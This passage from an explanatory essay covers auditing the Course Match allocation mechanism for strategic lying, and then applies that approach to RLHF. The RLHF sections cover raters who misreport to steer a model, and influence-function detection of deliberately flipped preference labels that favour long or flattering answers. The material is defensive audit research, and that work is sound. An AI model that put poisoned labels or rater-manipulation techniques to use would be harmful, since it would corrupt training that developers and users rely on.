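1. Raise or lower her score for one course, by a factor of 2, 40, 800 or 16,000.
2. Run the allocation five times with new random budgets, and use her original scores to judge the schedules she gets.
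3. Keep the change that helps her most, and look for further changes until none helps.
4. Retest any lie that seems to work on 33 new draws, then on 67 more, and finally on another 100, dropping it if the gain could easily be luck.

The retests matter because five runs are very few, and many of the lies that looked profitable at first were not.

Speed matters because the audit requires so many allocations. With 500 students, 50 courses and two directions for each change, there are 50,000 single changes to try, and running each five times takes 250,000 allocations. At ten minutes per allocation, one computer would need almost five years. The researchers also saved time by testing several students' lies in the same run.

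The researchers ran the search under two assumptions about what a student knows. In one, she knows exactly what everyone else will report but not how the budget lottery will turn out. In the other, she knows only what students at her school generally want, so each run draws a new set of classmates from the real reports. They also ran the search on Harvard's draft, to check that it could find gaming where economists already knew gaming was possible.

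### How a safeguard helped a liar

At one of the larger schools, the search found a simple lie that the researchers had failed to predict in more than a year of work on the algorithm. They explain it with an invented example.

Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a computing course. Alice is even keener to do independent research with her adviser, and would like to do both. Research has unlimited places, so its price is always zero. Bob's second choice is economics, which is cheap but already full. Suppose the lottery gives Alice the slightly larger budget. The computer then has two obvious options:

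| | Alice gets | Bob gets | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice can afford computing | Computing and research | Economics | Economics has one student too many |
| Bob can afford computing | Research | Computing | None |

The computer ranks the second option higher and can produce it by moving Alice's budget just below Bob's. The rule against envy doesn't stop the computer from giving Bob the seat, although it should protect Alice because she started with more. The rule compares only her schedule with his, and she doesn't envy him because she truly prefers research to computing.

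Suppose Alice falsely ranks research below computing. She now appears to envy Bob, so the computer can't choose the second option and has to find another solution, which gives Alice a better chance of getting both courses. She risks nothing, because research is free and she will get it anyway. She also doesn't need to know how the lottery will turn out or exactly what other students want. Her lie works only because of the rule, which the researchers had added to prevent gaming.

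### Contested envy-freeness

The researchers illustrate the flaw with two drivers. Eric would rather have Mohammad's Porsche than his own Honda, but his children are sitting in the Honda, and he wouldn't trade them for any car. If we compare everything in each car, Eric doesn't envy Mohammad. But no one else is competing for Eric's children, so we should check whether he would prefer the Porsche with his children in it.

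In course allocation, free courses are like the children. The researchers call a course contested if it has a positive price. A student has contested envy of a classmate if she would prefer some combination of the classmate's courses and free courses to her own schedule. Under the repaired rule, no student may have contested envy of anyone ranked below her. Alice prefers computing and research together to research alone, so the rule now protects her without her having to lie.

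The original A-CEEI meets this stricter condition too, because a student whose budget covers someone else's courses can always add free ones. The repair restored a protection that students lost when the computer began adjusting their budgets.

The table shows the results for the school where lying worked. The gains are averages for the students who could benefit.

| | Could gain, knowing everyone's reports | Average gain | Could gain, knowing only general demand | Average gain |
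|---|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithm, no rule about envy | 21 | 13.5% | 20 | 7.4% |
| With the original rule | 15 | 8.5% | 11 | 4.7% |
| With contested envy-freeness | 1 | 0.02% | 0 | – |
| Harvard's draft | 107 | 23.5% | 117 | 20.7% |

According to the study's text, about 7% of students could gain without a rule about envy, although 21 out of about 500 is closer to 4%. Either way, the repair almost eliminated the problem. Under the draft, about a fifth of the students could have gained.

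At the other two schools, at most one student could gain under any version of the new algorithm, and always by less than 1%. Under the draft, between 63 and 87 students could gain. The original rule and the repaired one both satisfy the formal standard for large markets, so the theory did not show that one would be much easier to game at a school of this size.

Some lies can still work after the repair. Suppose Alice wants only the computing course, while Bob wants economics most and computing as well. If Bob's budget is large enough, he buys both and Alice gets nothing. But Alice can falsely list economics as her second choice. If she then misses computing, she will take economics, which is already full, and put it one student over capacity. The computer can avoid this by leaving Bob just short of the price of both courses, so he buys only economics and Alice gets computing. The lie is risky,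 though, because if economics has a spare seat, Alice may end up in a course she doesn't want.

### What the search could miss

The audit measured every gain against the scores students had entered. If some students had lied or made mistakes in their scores, the researchers were looking for ways to get those students schedules they didn't really want.

The search tried only changes to course scores, adding them one at a time. Real students might find better strategies or coordinate false reports with friends. But the search could rerun the allocation with classmates' reports, which no real student could do. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

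The three schools were small, and Wharton has more than three times as many students as the larger two. More students should make it harder for any one of them to gain, but the researchers don't know why one school was vulnerable and a similar one wasn't. The vulnerable school had two courses so popular that their prices exceeded some students' entire budgets. A school with such courses has particular reason to run the audit on its own data.

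The original A-CEEI, which set budgets only by chance and seniority, was too slow to test. The researchers suspect that a lie like Alice's false second choice might work there too, because her extra demand would slightly raise the price of economics and make it harder for Bob to afford both courses. We therefore can't tell from the audit whether students could have gained by lying during Course Match's early years.

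The comparison with the draft also doesn't hold everywhere. Budish and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Wright and Vorobeychik that adapted both rules to forming teams. In a test based on 17 students who ranked one another, the adapted A-CEEI was easier to game than the adapted draft.

An audit by outsiders would be more credible, because Budish and Othman have ties to Cognomos. Still, the published study describes the loophole in enough detail for a rival to use it against them.

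### What prices can explain

A rule that nobody can game may still be hard to trust. One complaint about A-CEEI was that it was a "black box". Students entered their scores and received a schedule without seeing how the mechanism produced it.

Prices address part of this complaint. Suppose Chloe has 5,000 tokens and wants both Negotiation, at 2,800, and Venture Capital, at 2,600, but gets only Venture Capital. The school can tell her that the two courses together cost 400 tokens more than she had, and that she scored Venture Capital higher. She can check this with a calculator. If she actually prefers Negotiation, she learns that her scores were wrong and can correct them next term.

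Negotiation's price of 2,800 is much harder to explain, because it depends on what every student reported, and other prices might have matched seats and students just as well. The new algorithm also makes budgets harder to explain. Chloe might miss a course by 10 tokens and then discover that the algorithm had cut her budget by 30. A school that uses it should show students both their initial and final budgets. With the repaired rule, the school can also tell Chloe that nobody who started with less got courses she would have preferred, even with free courses added.

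Chloe can't tell from prices whether the school followed its own rule for everyone else. Grigoryan and Möller (2023) study this problem in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*. People don't see one another's reports, so they may not notice when an organizer departs from the promised rule. Common mechanisms differ greatly in how easily people can catch this. For school admissions, they show that applicants may not notice some departures from deferred acceptance unless they see everyone's rankings and scores.

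A serial dictatorship with a public order is easier for students to check than A-CEEI. If Chloe is told a course is full, she can show that the rule was broken by finding one classmate who chose after her and got a seat. Under A-CEEI, a school could secretly give a place in Negotiation to a donor's child. The price would rise slightly, and the student who lost her seat would see only that the course was over her budget. An auditor with all the reports, budgets and prices could see that the donor's child had a schedule priced above the child's budget, without repeating the search for prices.

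### Can a rater gain by misreporting?

An AI developer could borrow Budish and colleagues' method by changing one rater's answers, retraining the model and checking whether she would prefer the new model. The developer would need separate evidence of what she wants, such as answers she gave when they had no consequences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved how much damage one strategic rater can do in the worst case. An audit could show whether similar damage is possible with a developer's real raters and data.

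Retraining is the main obstacle. If a reward model took an hour to train, 250,000 reruns would take more than 28 years on one machine. That excludes the reinforcement learning that follows, which matters because raters who want to steer a model care about its final behavior.

A developer can instead estimate a label's effect without retraining. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calculates how a reward model's error on trusted comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more. The calculation uses each label's gradient, a list of numbers describing how training on that label would adjust the model's parameters. In the paper's experiments, one gradient took up 160 megabytes, so storing them for 15,000 labels would require about 2.4 terabytes. Compressing each gradient to 256 kilobytes reduces the total to about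 4 gigabytes.

To test the method, they reversed some labels to favour longer or more flattering answers. The method detected the reversed labels better than several alternatives did, including asking GPT-4o. They then applied it to the original labels in a public dataset from Anthropic. Human annotators judged that 47 of 100 labels it flagged were wrong. A developer who deleted every flagged label would therefore discard about as many good labels as bad ones.

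The results also depend on who chooses the trusted comparisons. Min and colleagues used concise answers to detect a bias towards length, and objective ones to detect flattery. If a developer used comparisons that reflected only the majority's views, the method could flag a minority's honest answers as harmful. Using the method to measure influence is safer than using it to decide whose answers to remove. A developer that records who gave each label could add up the influence estimates for each rater's labels and see whether a few people have an unusually large effect.

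In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two AI models and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. Their method estimates which votes affect the ranking most, then removes them and recalculates the ranking exactly to check the estimate. This takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

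Removing two of Chatbot Arena's 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. The top two models were versions of GPT-4 with very similar scores, so the change is better evidence of a near tie than of a corrupt vote. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

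A leaderboard is easy to recalculate because it has only one score for each model. A reward model can have billions of parameters, and estimates of each rater's effect on it may be wrong. But a developer could follow the same plan by using those estimates to find the few dozen raters who seem to have the most influence, and retraining the model only to check them. Budish and colleagues also began with a rough search, then tested the lies that looked promising more thoroughly.

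A search that finds no weakness in a rule is only weak evidence that the rule is safe. Huang and colleagues warn that their method can miss small sets of votes that would change a ranking. An and Du describe the same problem in tests of learned auctions, where a poor search underestimates what a bidder could gain. Researchers have proved limits on such gains for some trained auction networks, but only in restricted settings. Until better proofs exist, a developer should report how thoroughly it searched as well as what it found. It should also keep the details of any successful manipulation private until it has fixed the flaw.

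### Do the results match what people choose?

In Wharton's laboratory experiment, judging schedules by students' own scores exaggerated A-CEEI's lead over the auction. Judging a model by the reward model used to train it could exaggerate its improvement in the same way. A developer should therefore also show people answers from the new model and an alternative, without saying which is which, and ask them to choose.

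The margin of error depends on how many people take part. With 400 independent choices, it is about 5 percentage points, so a 55% majority for the new model could just barely be due to chance. If only 20 of those choices come from members of a minority, the margin for that group is about 22 points. A developer who wants to know whether the new model serves that minority better has to recruit many more of its members.

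People's choices can also be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* showed that leaving out inconsistent raters can change the result. An auditor could calculate the result with and without these raters. If the new model wins only when they are left out, the audit is inconclusive.

A rule can match most of people's choices and still fail on important ones. An and Du describe experiments by Hornischer and Terzopoulou with neural networks that had learned to imitate voting rules. The networks usually picked the right winner but often violated the principles behind the rules, especially on unfamiliar sets of votes. Most sets of votes don't test those principles, so a network can violate them and still score well. An auditor should therefore add cases that test particular principles, such as pairs of answers where everyone prefers the same one.

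A developer can compare two existing models without retraining, but a full comparison of two ways of combining preferences requires training a model with each. A test that needs less computation is to generate several answers from one model, find the answer that each method's reward model scores highest, and ask people which of the two they prefer. This test could miss problems that appear only when training pushes a model hard towards high scores, so the developer would still need to test the finished model.

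### Which groups lose?

An allocation can treat individual students fairly and still give some groups worse results than others. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) tries to prevent this in markets with equal budgets by adjusting people's valuations before calculating an allocation. If a school did this, a student's schedule might no longer be the best one she could afford by her own scores, and the school could no longer fully explain her schedule using prices.

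Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked for differences in how closely seven publicly available reward models matched the survey answers of different groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, with higher scores becoming larger percentages. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers people in each group had given. One survey covered 493 questions and 60 groups, defined by features such as age, income and religion.

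Overall agreement depended mostly on the model. In a second dataset, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the models tended to match the same groups best. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67, with 0.91 for income groups and only 0.05 for citizenship. The models came closest to the views of people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting a model to take a particular group's point of view did not remove the differences.

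These comparisons call for caution. A reward model that scores every answer nearly the same will produce nearly equal percentages, which will best match groups whose members disagree among themselves, even if the model doesn't favour their views. The models also date from about 2023, and a survey answer is very different from a chatbot's reply to someone who needs help. The consistency is still worrying, because several developers could disadvantage the same groups without knowing it.

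An auditor can repeat Elle's test on a new reward model without retraining it. Measuring how much each group loses by sharing a model with everyone else takes more training, because the comparison requires a separate model for each group. Sixty groups would require 60 more training runs, and combinations such as older people with low incomes would require many more. The auditor could start with the groups that seem worst served and have each group's reward model pick the best of several existing answers, which would give a rough estimate of the group's loss.

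### Can outsiders reproduce the result?

Chatbot Arena had published past votes, so Huang and colleagues could recalculate its rankings, identify the two votes that changed the winner, and read the answers people had compared. Min and colleagues used comparisons published by Anthropic to train a reward model on a single graphics card. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about how a developer's data combines people's preferences, even with a fairly small model.

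Auditors are much less likely to be able to repeat the whole process for a leading AI system. Even if they could afford the training, random choices in the process would probably produce a slightly different model. They can more realistically check whether the published comparisons lead to a similar ranking of outputs, and whether the developer's own reward model matches it. The developer could help by letting auditors submit outputs and see their scores, which requires no retraining and doesn't reveal the model itself.

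Published comparisons are less useful without information about who made them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests, for example, that raters under long-term psychological strain may prefer different answers, and that training could pass their preferences on to a model. Averaging over many raters would not necessarily remove the effect. The paper proposes an audit that outsiders could use to check a model's answers for the predicted pattern. Finding the pattern would not prove that strain caused it, and researchers would need data on individual raters or controlled experiments to show that.

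A developer could replace raters' names with codes and publish which answers it removed and how much weight it gave the rest. Auditors could then check whether a few people supplied most of the comparisons, or whether the developer's filters mainly removed one side of a disagreement. But someone who answers hundreds of questions about politics or health may still be identifiable. In that case, the developer could give the full records to an independent auditor and publish only a summary.

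Each rater could also see her own record, including any answers the developer had left out. She could then catch mistakes that affected her, as Chloe could by checking her schedule against the prices. But she couldn't tell whether the developer had discarded someone else's answers, so the auditor would need to see everyone's.
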